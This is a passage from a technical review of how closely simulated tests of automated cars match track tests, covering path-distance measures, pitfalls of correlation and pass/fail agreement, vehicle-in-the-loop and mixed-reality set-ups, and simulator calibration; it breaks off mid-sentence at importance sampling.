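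Hungar and colleagues note that the gap was large enough for the car to go first. With a gap that large, a detection error of a metre or two does not change the software's decision. The same error could reverse the decision if the gap were close to the smallest one the software accepts, so the left turn is weak evidence about borderline cases.

The team also compared speed over time against a band of ±1 m/s, which it called illustrative, and the simulation stayed inside it. That band is wide for a junction, because a simulated car that is 1 m/s too fast for three seconds ends up 3 metres too far ahead. A car travelling at 5 m/s covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, and a timing error of that size could change the run's grade on the Mcity scale for how closely two road users cross.

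Hungar and colleagues conclude that simulation can replicate reality accurately and help validate Level 4 systems if accurate models of the car's components and surroundings are available. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. They say perception models need particular attention, because the lidar models in their study produced too few ghost objects.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found the opposite pattern in *Mind the Gap!*, which compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with its digital twin. The neural networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. Each steering command changes the next camera image, so small differences can build up over a drive. Part of the difference in position may come from measurement, because the simulator reported the exact position while the researchers had to estimate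 the real car's position from its camera images.

In the same experiments, corrupted camera images caused more and worse failures on the physical car than in simulation, while deliberately misleading changes to the images had less effect. The simulator therefore gave false confidence about corrupted images and false alarms about misleading ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) also used a small car and added two set-ups that mix real and simulated parts.

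A simulated run and a track run can also give the same pass/fail result when the cars brake differently. In the motorway cut-in, the simulated brakes took effect after 1 second and the real ones after 1.3 seconds. At a gap of 22 metres, the simulated car has to brake at 4.2 m/s² and the real one at 5.6 m/s². Both pass because the limit is 6 m/s². At 18 metres both fail. A team that tested only these two gaps and compared only pass/fail results would find no disagreement, even though the simulated car passes and the real one fails at every gap between 18.3 and 21.3 metres. Comparing the braking figures at 22 metres would have revealed the error.

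Measures of distance between paths also leave things out. Hungar and colleagues describe two common ones. To compute the Hausdorff distance, a program measures from each point on the first path to the nearest point on the other and takes the largest of these distances. This ignores the order in which the car visited the points, which the Fréchet distance accounts for. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

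Suppose the real car drives 10 metres, reverses 5 metres and drives the 5 metres forward again, while the simulated car drives the 10 metres once. The Hausdorff distance is zero because both cars covered the same ground, but the Fréchet distance is 2.5 metres. Neither measure reflects timing when applied to the paths alone. Two cars that take the same line through a junction two seconds apart have a distance of zero on both measures, although one may hit an oncoming car that the other avoids.

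### Comparing only what the cameras detect

Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) studied perception in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*. They built one scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, each time in day, night, fog and rain versions. They then ran the real and simulated videos through a series-production object detector and compared its performance. Separate figures for each condition are useful because a simulator that is good enough by day may not be good enough in fog.

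A detector working on recorded video can't affect the drive, so this method doesn't show what its errors would do to the car. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 15 of 150 frames in both the real and the simulated video, a detection rate of 90% each time. In one video the misses are scattered and tracking software fills them in, but in the other they come in a row just as the pedestrian steps out. At 30 frames a second, that delays braking by half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres.

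Bamminger, Li and colleagues also start from proving-ground drives in *Evaluation of Perception Sensor Model Performance in Simulation based on Experimental Findings*. They convert the recorded measurements into input for a vehicle simulation to evaluate virtual sensors. This keeps errors in the other cars' movements out of the comparison, so they can attribute more of the remaining gap to the sensor models.

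### High correlation with large errors

Volvo Cars engineers ran each of three scenarios five times at AstaZero. The correlation between simulation and track was mostly above 0.9, but relative errors reached 44%.

These results are compatible because correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Multiplying one of them by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation. If the real distances in three runs are 10, 20 and 30 metres and the simulated ones are 14.4, 28.8 and 43.2 metres, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated distance is 44% too long.

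A high correlation between real and simulated runs can hide a large error, especially in speed curves. If a real car brakes from 72 km/h at 5 m/s² and a simulated one brakes at 6 m/s², both speeds fall in a straight line, so the correlation while both are braking is exactly 1. But the real car needs 40 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 33.3 metres, so the simulation could show the car stopping before it reaches a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

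Relative errors can mislead in the other direction, by making a small difference look large. If the real car stops 50 centimetres from a dummy and the simulated one stops at 72 centimetres, the relative error is 44%, but the difference is only 22 centimetres. A team therefore has to report errors in metres and seconds, alongside the margin by which the car passed the test.

The engineers also tuned the range of the simulated sensors to the track data. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it makes agreement on the same runs weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because some of the agreement comes from the tuning. A stronger check would be to tune the sensors on two scenarios and test the prediction on the third.

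### Simulated failures at GoMentum Station

The experiments so far compared a few hand-picked cases. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to suggest cases, then checked its predictions with a real car. They ran the track tests at GoMentum Station, a proving ground in Concord, California, with 48 intersections. LG Electronics' simulation team had built a digital twin of part of the site, as Rong, Shin and colleagues (2020) explain in *LGSVL Simulator*.

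The researchers described the scenario in Scenic, a language for specifying which features of a scene are fixed and which can vary. Software then generated thousands of test cases and ran them in the twin. Based on the results, the team selected seven cases and ran them on the track 23 times in total.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
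| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

On the track, five of the eight runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 it had predicted to be safe were safe (93.3%).

Rong and colleagues conclude that simulation is effective at identifying relevant tests for the track, and their results support this. A track run was about nine times as likely to be unsafe if the simulator had marked the case unsafe rather than safe. At 36 runs a day, a team would see about 22 unsafe runs if it tested only cases marked unsafe, compared with two or three if it tested only cases marked safe.

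The results give much less support for replacing track tests with simulation. Even if the 15 runs were independent and typical, one unsafe run would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 28% (95% upper bound). The runs are also repeats of only seven cases. If the simulator is wrong about a case, it is likely to be wrong about most of its repeats, so the evidence is weaker than 23 separate tests would provide.

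The share of matching verdicts depends heavily on which cases a team selects. In the cut-in example, the simulator is wrong only for gaps between 18.3 and 21.3 metres. If the team draws gaps evenly between 10 and 60 metres, simulation and track agree in 94% of cases. With the same simulator, agreement is 70% for gaps between 15 and 25 metres and 100% for gaps above 25 metres. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the team also reports how close the cases were to the border between pass and fail.

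### Trusting simulation only near confirmed cases

In *Cross-Verification*, a poster from the PEGASUS project, Groh, Wagner and colleagues assume that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole, so they propose confirming it one case at a time. A team records a real drive, replays it in simulation and checks that the driving software behaves the same way. If it does, the team may vary the case slightly in simulation and count the variations as test evidence, but it may not count simulated cases far from any confirmed drive.

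Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, tried this with a prototype car that was driving itself at 100 km/h when another vehicle cut in from the left and braked. A satellite system accurate to 1 centimetre provided the ground truth. The researchers fitted smooth curves to the other vehicle's recorded motion and replayed it in simulation, where the same driving software was free to respond.

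The simulated car reacted about one second earlier than the real car and moved into the left lane, while the real car only braked. The researchers' risk score, which reflects how much time the car has left to avoid a crash, was more than ten times higher in the real drive. Anyone relying on the simulation would have had false confidence in how the software handles this cut-in.

Wagner and colleagues traced the cause by replaying the drive twice, once from the ground truth and once from the car's own sensor data. The sensors had placed the other vehicle about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h that error accounts for only 0.05 seconds of the delay. Most of the delay came from the sensors' estimates of the other vehicle's speed and heading, which lagged behind its real motion. Fitting the curves to the recorded positions removed that lag, so the simulated car detected the braking sooner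 than the real car had, even in the replay from sensor data.

The team suggested adding sensor models that reproduce the lag for each type of scenario, but had not built them. It then simulated 300 variations of the cut-in, and their risk scores clustered around the first simulated replay's score, so small changes to the case produced similar results. But the variations resemble the replay that failed to match the real drive, so under the team's own rule they can't yet count as evidence.

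Wagner and colleagues leave open how far a variation may go after a successful replay. Suppose a team confirms the motorway cut-in at a gap of 25 metres, where the simulated car and the real car both pass. If the team then reduces the gap to 20 metres in simulation, the simulated car still passes, braking at 5 m/s², but the real car would need 7.1 m/s² and fail. The 5-metre change is too large because the real car's border between pass and fail lies between the two gaps. The permitted range should therefore be narrower near that border, and the team needs track runs to locate it.

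### Two simulators that disagreed

The result of a simulated test can also depend on which simulator is used. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested the same pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian and no buildings. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous cases, and collected 400 in each simulator.

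The researchers classed a case as unsafe if the car and the pedestrian came within 1 metre or half a second of a collision and the system failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran the cases from each simulator in the other.

| Where the search found the cases | Unsafe cases | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

In 106 of the PreScan failures, the car and the pedestrian never came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC. In another 45 they came dangerously close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The warning system doesn't brake, so it didn't affect the car's path, and the differences in distance must come from the simulators' own models of how cars and people move. Conversely, 38 of the 171 PreScan cases in which the system had detected the pedestrian became unsafe in Pro-SiVIC.

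In both simulators, the system missed the pedestrian in every case where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Conclusions about which walking speeds or starting positions cause problems did not hold across the two.

The search itself may explain part of the disagreement. A program that looks for the smallest distance between car and pedestrian will find real weaknesses in the warning system, but also any simulator quirk that brings the two closer together. Failures found this way in one simulator should therefore recur less often elsewhere than failures found in randomly drawn cases.

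Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. This helps expose quirks, but their experiment had no real car, so it can't show which simulator was more accurate. Two simulators can also share an error, such as leaving out the real car's computing delay, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

### What 235 studies compared

The experiments above are a small part of the research. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of them, and 91 report no hardware. Perception gets the most attention and positioning the least.

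The researchers sorted the measurements into families. A study can belong to several.

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or detections | 107 |
| Path, speed and other driving behaviour | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two of these families, nine from at least three and three from all four. Most studies therefore can't show whether an error in the sensor data changed the car's path, or whether a change in the path changed the verdict. Even studies that report several families may list them side by side without testing whether changes in one cause changes in another. Only eight studies report how often a system passed, failed or needed a human to take over.

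For their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched one database for peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, which excludes industrial reports. Car makers may have better evidence that they don't publish. Outsiders can't check much of the published work, since 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

A claim that a simulator is "validated" is therefore incomplete without the purpose it was validated for. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between using a simulator to find failures, to compare software versions, to decide on pass or fail, and to estimate risk on the road. Each use needs different evidence. The GoMentum results support using one simulator to find failures, but not to estimate a crash rate, because a simulator that wrongly passes one case in 15 could miss most of the danger.

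For pass/fail decisions, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for reporting all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts from sets of paired runs, as in the GoMentum table, with separate figures for routine and borderline cases. By the 3/*n* rule, a team that wants to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track needs about 300 cases drawn at random from the simulated passes, and the real car must pass them all. Fifteen runs, the number at AstaZero, could at best show that the share is below 18%.

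Some developers want to replace physical tests altogether. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares physical and simulated tests of driver assistance systems, with the aim of approving such systems entirely in simulation. A high correlation would not be enough to justify this, because an approval test is pass or fail, and a system can pass in simulation and fail on the track even when the two sets of results correlate perfectly.

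## Real cars driving among virtual traffic

Matched runs need a physical target for each case, and placing and resetting targets takes up much of a day on the track. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing keeps the real car and simulates some or all of its surroundings. The car drives on an empty track while its software responds to virtual cars and pedestrians. If the software fails to avoid a virtual pedestrian, the car hits nothing, and the next run can start at once.

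Removing the target could save a lot of track time. If it cut each run from ten minutes to three, a day at Mcity would yield 120 runs instead of 36. Each run would cost about $96 instead of $320, not counting the simulator and the engineers who operate it.

### The loop, step by step

A satellite and inertial unit in the real car measures its position, heading and speed, and a radio link sends them to a simulator with a model of the same track. The simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to the measured position, then advances the virtual road users by one small time step. They can respond to the copy, so a virtual driver can brake for the real car, which a dummy on a preset path can't do.

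Next, the simulator sends the result back to the car in one of two forms. One is an object list, which gives the position, speed, size and type of each nearby road user and goes straight to the planning software, bypassing perception. The other is altered sensor data, such as camera images with the pedestrian drawn in, which the perception software has to interpret. The car then chooses an action and carries it out with its real steering and brakes. The positioning unit measures the car's new position, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

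The car has to accept virtual objects as input, which open research cars do and production cars usually don't. Mcity's testers, for example, could not add a virtual child to the Tesla's object list.

### What a delay does

At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the loop between the car and the simulation takes that long, the car receives a scene computed for its earlier position, and a stationary virtual pedestrian ahead appears 1.4 metres too far away.

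With moving traffic, the error depends on where in the loop the delay occurs. Let the real car travel at speed *v* behind a virtual car at speed *u*. If the real car's position takes *t*₁ seconds to reach the simulated scene and the measured gap takes *t*₂ seconds to come back, the gap appears too long by

*e* = *vt*₁ + (*v* − *u*)*t*₂.

In the motorway cut-in, with the real car at 108 km/h, the virtual car at 72 km/h and a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, the error is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 metres, so a 20-metre gap appears as 22. The simulator can avoid the 1.5-metre part by sending map positions instead of distances, because the real car can subtract its own current position. The virtual car would then appear 1 metre too close, because its position is 50 milliseconds old when it arrives.

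When a gap appears longer than it is, the car brakes late, which produces false alarms. In the cut-in test case, a 0.2-second delay from the test equipment would raise the required braking from 5 to 6.25 m/s² and turn a pass into a fail.

Predicting the car's position removes much of the error caused by delay. Quan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, linked a real car to a simulated copy of its test site with a radio delay below 50 milliseconds. The car reports its state ten times a second, while the simulator may draw 60 frames a second. For each frame, the simulator estimates the car's current position by assuming it has kept the same speed and turning rate since its last report. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² during a 150-millisecond prediction, the estimate is off by only ½ × 7 × 0.15² metres, or about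 8 centimetres. Without prediction, the simulated car would be 2.1 metres behind at 50 km/h.

Quan's team measured differences in position of 0.8 to 3.6 centimetres between the real car and its virtual copy at eight moments one second apart. The team first matched the timestamps of the two records, so the figures show that the two worlds line up in space but may leave out some of the live delay. The team had not yet tested emergency braking or lane changes.

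A varying delay is harder to correct than a constant one. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and receives an update every 100 milliseconds. If one update uses a measurement of the car's position that is 50 milliseconds older than usual, a stationary virtual object appears to jump 0.7 metres, and software that estimates the object's speed from two successive positions is wrong by 7 m/s.

Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, met this problem when they mirrored three real vehicles from a test track in the CARLA simulator. The vehicles broadcast their positions, and two also shared what they had detected. When the simulator briefly slows down, these messages line up with different simulated moments, so the same test can unfold differently from run to run. The team says it can't synchronise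 the vehicles exactly with the simulation and has to repeat runs, and it plans to put every component on a common clock. The platform did combine the live messages and a virtual vehicle into a working map of occupied space, but the team hasn't yet measured how closely the platform's results match reality.

### What stays real in each set-up

| Set-up | Body and tyres | Sensors | Other road users |
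|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a test bench | Real wheels and brakes, simulated road | Real sensors given artificial signals, or bypassed | Usually virtual |
| Car on an empty track with simulated sensor data or an object list | Real | Simulated or bypassed | Virtual |
| Mixed reality on a track | Real | Real, with virtual objects inserted | Virtual, sometimes with real ones |

On a test bench, the car's wheels turn rollers that imitate road resistance. *From Code to Road* (2026) lists repeatable tests and small space requirements among the advantages, and describes benches that either send signals to the car's sensors or inject data downstream of them. A bench at the University of Tennessee also lets the wheels steer. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) reports using it to test a full-size Level 3 SUV in a virtual replica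 of road scenarios.

A car on a bench stays in place, so braking doesn't shift weight to the front tyres as it would on a road, and the simulation has to estimate air and rolling resistance. Benches are therefore useful for testing software, wiring and brake commands, but poorly suited to testing an emergency swerve.

In *Validation of X-in-the-Loop Approaches for Virtual Homologation of Automated Driving Functions*, Riedmaier, Nesensohn and colleagues ran the same automatic speed control for a Kia Soul on a proving ground, on a test bench and in simulation. They built the virtual scenarios from motion recorded on the track so that every set-up had the same inputs. They call the first correlations promising. On the track, the car ahead radioed its position to the Kia, so the comparison covered the control software and the vehicle but not the sensors.

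### Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop

Driving on an empty track restores real tyre behaviour and body movement. In *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop*, Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues (2022) connected an electric Smart Fortwo to the CARLA simulator and used motors to press its pedals and turn its steering column. The driving software ran on a computer outside the car. Only the car's position and the pedal and steering commands crossed the wireless link, so the amount of data didn't grow with the traffic. However, the test didn't include the delays of an on-board computer, which exceeded half a second on the car that He and Shi measured.

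After the software triggered the brakes, the Smart took 225 milliseconds on average to begin slowing, compared with 16 milliseconds for its simulated counterpart. A round trip over the wireless link took only 5 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.9 metres during the extra delay. Some of the delay probably comes from the motors on the pedals and would disappear in a car with electronic brake control, so this set-up may make a car seem slower to brake than it is.

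The team then repeated an approach to a stationary virtual car 12 times at 40 km/h. The standard deviation of the stopping position was 1 centimetre in simulation and 16 centimetres on the track. The real car also braked harder than the software commanded. This lengthened the time to collision, so the software released the brakes, and the car sped up slightly before braking again. The simulated brakes responded in proportion to the pedal and never produced this fault.

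In another scenario, a child ran out from behind parked cars. The car drove perfectly straight in simulation, but the real car wandered sideways. Its software mistook a parked virtual car for an obstacle in its lane and braked early, mostly at 40 and 50 km/h.

Drechsler and colleagues compared these drives with simulation but not with drives towards physical dummies. The experiment therefore exposes faults that the simulator missed, but it does not confirm that the Smart would behave the same way in front of a real object.

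Engineers working with the ZalaZONE proving ground in Zalaegerszeg, Hungary, developed a concept called scenario-in-the-loop. Drechsler and colleagues describe a 2021 version by Varga, Tettamanti and Szalay that sends object lists to the car over 5G and leaves only vehicle control on board. Its designers found that delay was the biggest problem, and the lists get longer in busy scenes. In *Methodology of highly automated and autonomous road vehicle testing* (2025), Tóth, who worked on the concept, proposes a way to use it in type approval, the official check that a vehicle type must pass before sale in the EU.

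### Mcity's laps with virtual traffic

Physical dummies become impractical when a test needs dozens of road users. To test in dense traffic, Liu and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware around Mcity, with simulated cars as the only other traffic. The simulation was synchronized with the track's real traffic lights, and each lap included junctions and roundabouts. The simulation sometimes made the virtual cars drive dangerously, because in simulation Autoware crashed only about once every 330 miles in ordinary traffic.

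The team bypassed perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every virtual car. In one run, the Lincoln was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car coming from the west ran the red light. The Lincoln braked but still hit it. In simulation, Autoware had shown a similar weakness at roundabouts, where it kept going until an aggressive driver was already in its path.

Liu and colleagues saw a variety of crashes on the track and describe them as consistent with the simulated ones. The main text gives no lap count or crash rate for the track, so the agreement concerns the kinds of crash and not their frequency. Both tests also used the same driving software and virtual traffic, and the software received the exact position of every road user. The laps therefore suggest that errors in the simulated brakes or steering didn't cause the simulated crashes, but they provide no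 evidence about what the Lincoln's cameras and lidar would have missed. Mcity's equipment can also feed altered camera images to the car, which would bring perception into the test.

### Mixed fleets at Tongji University

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform built at Tongji University in Shanghai. It has 14 real automated cars, driverless foam-covered vehicles for risky encounters, simulated traffic and virtual cars that people drive from simulators. Roadside sensors track ordinary cars without equipment, and the platform places copies of them in the virtual scene, accurate to within 10 centimetres.

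In one test, three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction using a cooperative driving program that had worked in simulation. A real car slowed more gently than its simulated version had, which caused another car to make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction. All six got through safely, but the simulation had not predicted the stop.

Cui and colleagues also compared the platform with fully real drives in five scenarios, including lane changes and roundabouts, and found a correlation of at least 0.985 in each. Before computing the correlations, they applied dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the timing of two records until they match as well as possible. If a car braked half a second late, this matching could remove much of the error. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about delay, one of the platform's main risks. The mixed runs also showed more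 oscillation than the real ones, which the team attributes mainly to delay and to simplified models of the virtual vehicles.

### Four test methods on one small car

None of these full-size experiments compares simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and real driving on the same task. Lambertenghi and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 with a small indoor car that carried a camera and a depth sensor. In their vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it used live data from its own sensors with virtual obstacles inserted.

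They tested an end-to-end neural network that had learned to steer from about 180,000 real camera images, and a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. The easy scenario had obstacles on straight sections of track, while the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A further scenario used a different track in an unfamiliar room, without vehicle-in-the-loop runs. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

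| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

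The clearest result came from the end-to-end system, which in the hard scenario failed every run with simulated images and none with real ones. Using a real chassis with the simulated images didn't help, as the car's path was slightly further from its real-world path (a Fréchet distance of 3.55 metres instead of 3.25). In mixed reality the distance was 0.30 metres. In the new room, simulation instead made the system look too reliable, because the network failed with the room's real background but not with the simulator's plain images.

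The simulated images were too different from what the network had learned. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.21 against real images with obstacles, while the mixed images scored 0.93.

For the modular system, the failure counts alone are weaker evidence. A system that fails half the time would fail two or fewer of eight runs about 14% of the time, so two failures don't differ reliably from four. The match between four failures on the real track and four in mixed reality is also partly luck, since eight runs at that failure rate give exactly four failures only 27% of the time. The locations of the failures are better evidence. On the real track, the car left the lane twice and hit an obstacle twice. In mixed reality it did the same, with the collisions in the same place and the lane departures slightly displaced. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, it hit a different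 obstacle and left the lane somewhere else.

Lambertenghi's team then bypassed the modular system's perception by giving it the true positions of the obstacles. The system passed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation. The four real-world failures therefore came from perception, and a test that supplies an object list, as Mcity's laps did, would have missed them.

The team also sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. Left turns were 45% tighter in simulation than in reality. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs removed this error, as expected, because the same physical car carried out the same commands. However, they were less accurate than simulation for braking. The real car stopped in 18 centimetres, the simulated car in about 2 centimetres less, and the vehicle-in-the-loop car in 5 centimetres more. A delay of about 0.1 seconds in the brake command would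 be enough to explain the extra distance.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to full-size cars. It used two indoor tracks, stationary obstacles and few repeats, and a small car doesn't reproduce the suspension or weight distribution of a full-size one. The simulator's images were not photorealistic, which probably made pure simulation look worse than it would have with a better renderer. The team expects full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though not to the same degree.

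Mixed reality also had easier conditions than it would outdoors. Indoor cameras can track a car far better than satellites can, and the tracking system here was accurate to less than a millimetre. In the throttle tests the car averaged 0.6 m/s, so it moved 3 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay. A car at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres in that time.

### Where inserted objects go wrong

To add an obstacle to a camera image, Lambertenghi and colleagues drew the simulated object over the real picture. For the depth sensor, they compared the real and simulated distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one. These rules can conflict, for example when a virtual child walks behind a real parked van. The depth data correctly shows only the van, but the camera image shows the child in front of it. Software that combines the two sensors then receives contradictory data that a real street would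 not produce. An empty track avoids this problem, but it also lacks the parked cars that make children hard to see.

Alignment gets worse away from the centre of the picture. For two obstacles side by side, the overlap between their real and inserted outlines fell from 75% of their combined area at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres. At full size, a heading error of half a degree shifts an inserted pedestrian 40 metres away by 35 centimetres. Delay adds to this error when the car turns. At 20 degrees a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds shifts an object 30 metres away by about a metre, so an inserted pedestrian appears to slide across the real road.

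Lighting causes errors that are harder to measure. If a cloud passes over the track, the real road darkens, but the virtual pedestrian stays bright unless the renderer dims it too. Real headlights don't light a virtual pedestrian at night, and a virtual truck casts no shadow on real asphalt unless the software adds one. A virtual pedestrian who stands out from the background may be easier to detect than a real one, and the test would then give false confidence.

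Radar is the most difficult sensor to include. An engineer can draw a virtual car into a camera image, but a radar measures echoes of its own signal. A radar target simulator can receive that signal and return a false echo, but Drechsler and colleagues note that these devices are bulky, which makes them hard to carry in a test car. Engineers can instead insert calculated detections into the radar's output, but this requires access to that output and a good model of how objects reflect radar signals. If a team leaves radar out of the simulation, the camera image shows a car ahead but the radar doesn't detect one, so software that accepts an object only when both sensors detect it may ignore the virtual car.

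Better sensor data wouldn't correct the behaviour of the virtual drivers, which can affect a test's result. When a safety driver takes over in VP-AutoTest, the platform continues the drive in simulation to find out whether the software would have coped. In one left turn, the safety driver braked for an oncoming car travelling at 19 km/h. In the simulated continuation, the software went first and the oncoming driver slowed down, so Cui and colleagues count the takeover as unnecessary. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the oncoming driver would yield, and a real driver who didn't might have hit the car.

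People can replace some of these models. Quan's platform, like VP-AutoTest, lets remote users drive virtual cars around the real one. In Quan's tests, data took 100 to 300 milliseconds to travel between users through a cloud server. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 4.2 metres in that time, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision or to hide a collision. The remote drivers also know that nobody can get hurt, so they may take gaps they would refuse on a road.

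## Combining a few track runs with many simulated ones

A car driving among virtual traffic can make more runs in a day than one facing physical dummies, but still far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. A simulator can make enough runs, but its errors affect all of them. Several methods combine a small number of real runs with many simulated ones, and each removes only some of the simulator's errors.

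### Calibration and held-back runs

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements from a real car. To calibrate braking, a team might measure stopping distances on the track and then adjust the simulator's friction coefficient and brake delay.

A good match doesn't prove that the adjusted values are right. Suppose the real car has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a delay of 0.5 seconds, so it stops from 50 km/h in 19.2 metres. A simulator with a coefficient of 0.9 and a delay of 0.6 seconds gives almost the same distance, because the two errors nearly cancel. At 100 km/h they no longer do, and the real car needs 2.7 metres more to stop than the simulated one. If the simulated car stops just short of an obstacle, the real one hits it at 23 km/h.

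To catch such errors, a team holds back some of its track runs. It fits the simulator to the others, freezes the fitted values and checks whether the simulator predicts the held-back runs. The held-back runs have to differ from the others in a way that would reveal the error. In this example, the error would show up in a stop from 100 km/h but not in another stop from 50 km/h.

*muSync-GS* (2026), which generates driving videos with weather and road hazards, follows this procedure. Its developers fitted 40 values, including tyre force and body pitch, and froze them before testing on held-back cases. The reference measurements came from CarSim, a vehicle simulator, so the test measures how well one simulator predicts another.

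Holding back runs to check a model is harder when real data are scarce. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, the researchers had no tyre data for their race car, so they fitted the tyre model to a recorded lap at Monza and judged the fit on the same lap. The fitted model still missed the lap's largest sideways error by about 0.1 metres on average. Adjusting it to come closer made the match over the rest of the lap much worse, so the tyre settings were probably not the cause of the mismatch.

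The researchers also simulated the lap at other speeds. In gentle driving, reducing grip by 10% changed the model's behavior less than any other modification did. Near the limit of grip, the same reduction had over 18 times the effect of any simplification of the model. Recordings of ordinary driving are therefore a poor basis for calibrating a simulation of an emergency stop.

Simulated drivers need calibration too, and the data for that has to come from public roads. In *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) use data that an automated car's own sensors recorded in traffic. They first match the overall speed and density of traffic, then how individual drivers follow other cars and change lanes. They cite research in which a 20% error in reproducing such interactions distorted a safety estimate by up to 135%.

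### Searching for the cases worth driving

A simulator can also help a team decide which cases to drive on the track. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that uses the results of each simulated run to choose the next one.

The team first chooses a danger score, such as the shortest time to collision in a run. It then simulates a few cases spread across the parameter ranges, typically two to five per parameter, or 10 to 25 runs for the five quantities in the cut-in. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these scores to estimate the score of every untried case and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program draws one score surface at random from those that fit the scores so far, simulates the case where that surface is highest, and updates the model. Because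 the surface can also peak where the model is uncertain, the search explores new regions as well as those already found to be dangerous.

Awasthi and colleagues tried this on a motion planner for a straight two-lane highway. The search found failures, such as leaving the road, with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. But the search could stop once it had found a failure in every dangerous region that the grid had already revealed. A team using the search instead of the grid wouldn't know those regions in advance, so it couldn't tell when it had found them all.

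Testers can then run the worst cases on the track, as they did at GoMentum Station, where most runs that simulation had marked unsafe were unsafe with the real car. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't give a crash rate. If a search selects 40 cases and the car fails 24 of them on the track, the 60% failure rate mostly reflects how good the search is. A better search might find 36 failures among 40 cases with the same car. The search also doesn't show whether the failing cases make up a tenth of all real cut-ins or a millionth.

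The search also misses failures that the simulator doesn't predict. In the motorway cut-in, the simulator wrongly predicts a pass for gaps between 18.3 and 21.3 metres, so a search for the worst cases directs the team to shorter gaps. A team can guard against this by using some track runs to test cases drawn at random from the simulated passes. A fault confined to a narrow range of cases can also go undetected, because the Gaussian process assumes that similar cases have similar scores.

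Liu and colleagues choose Mcity's test cases to cover each scenario rather than to find its worst point. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They also assume that this holds over a smaller range for harder cases, so they place those cases closer together. In their cut-in example, they assume the chance of a hidden failure within that range is zero. Their 95% confidence target depends on this assumption and is not a crash rate.

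### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does give a crash rate, because each result gets a weight that corrects for the extra dangerous cases. The estimate from *n* runs is

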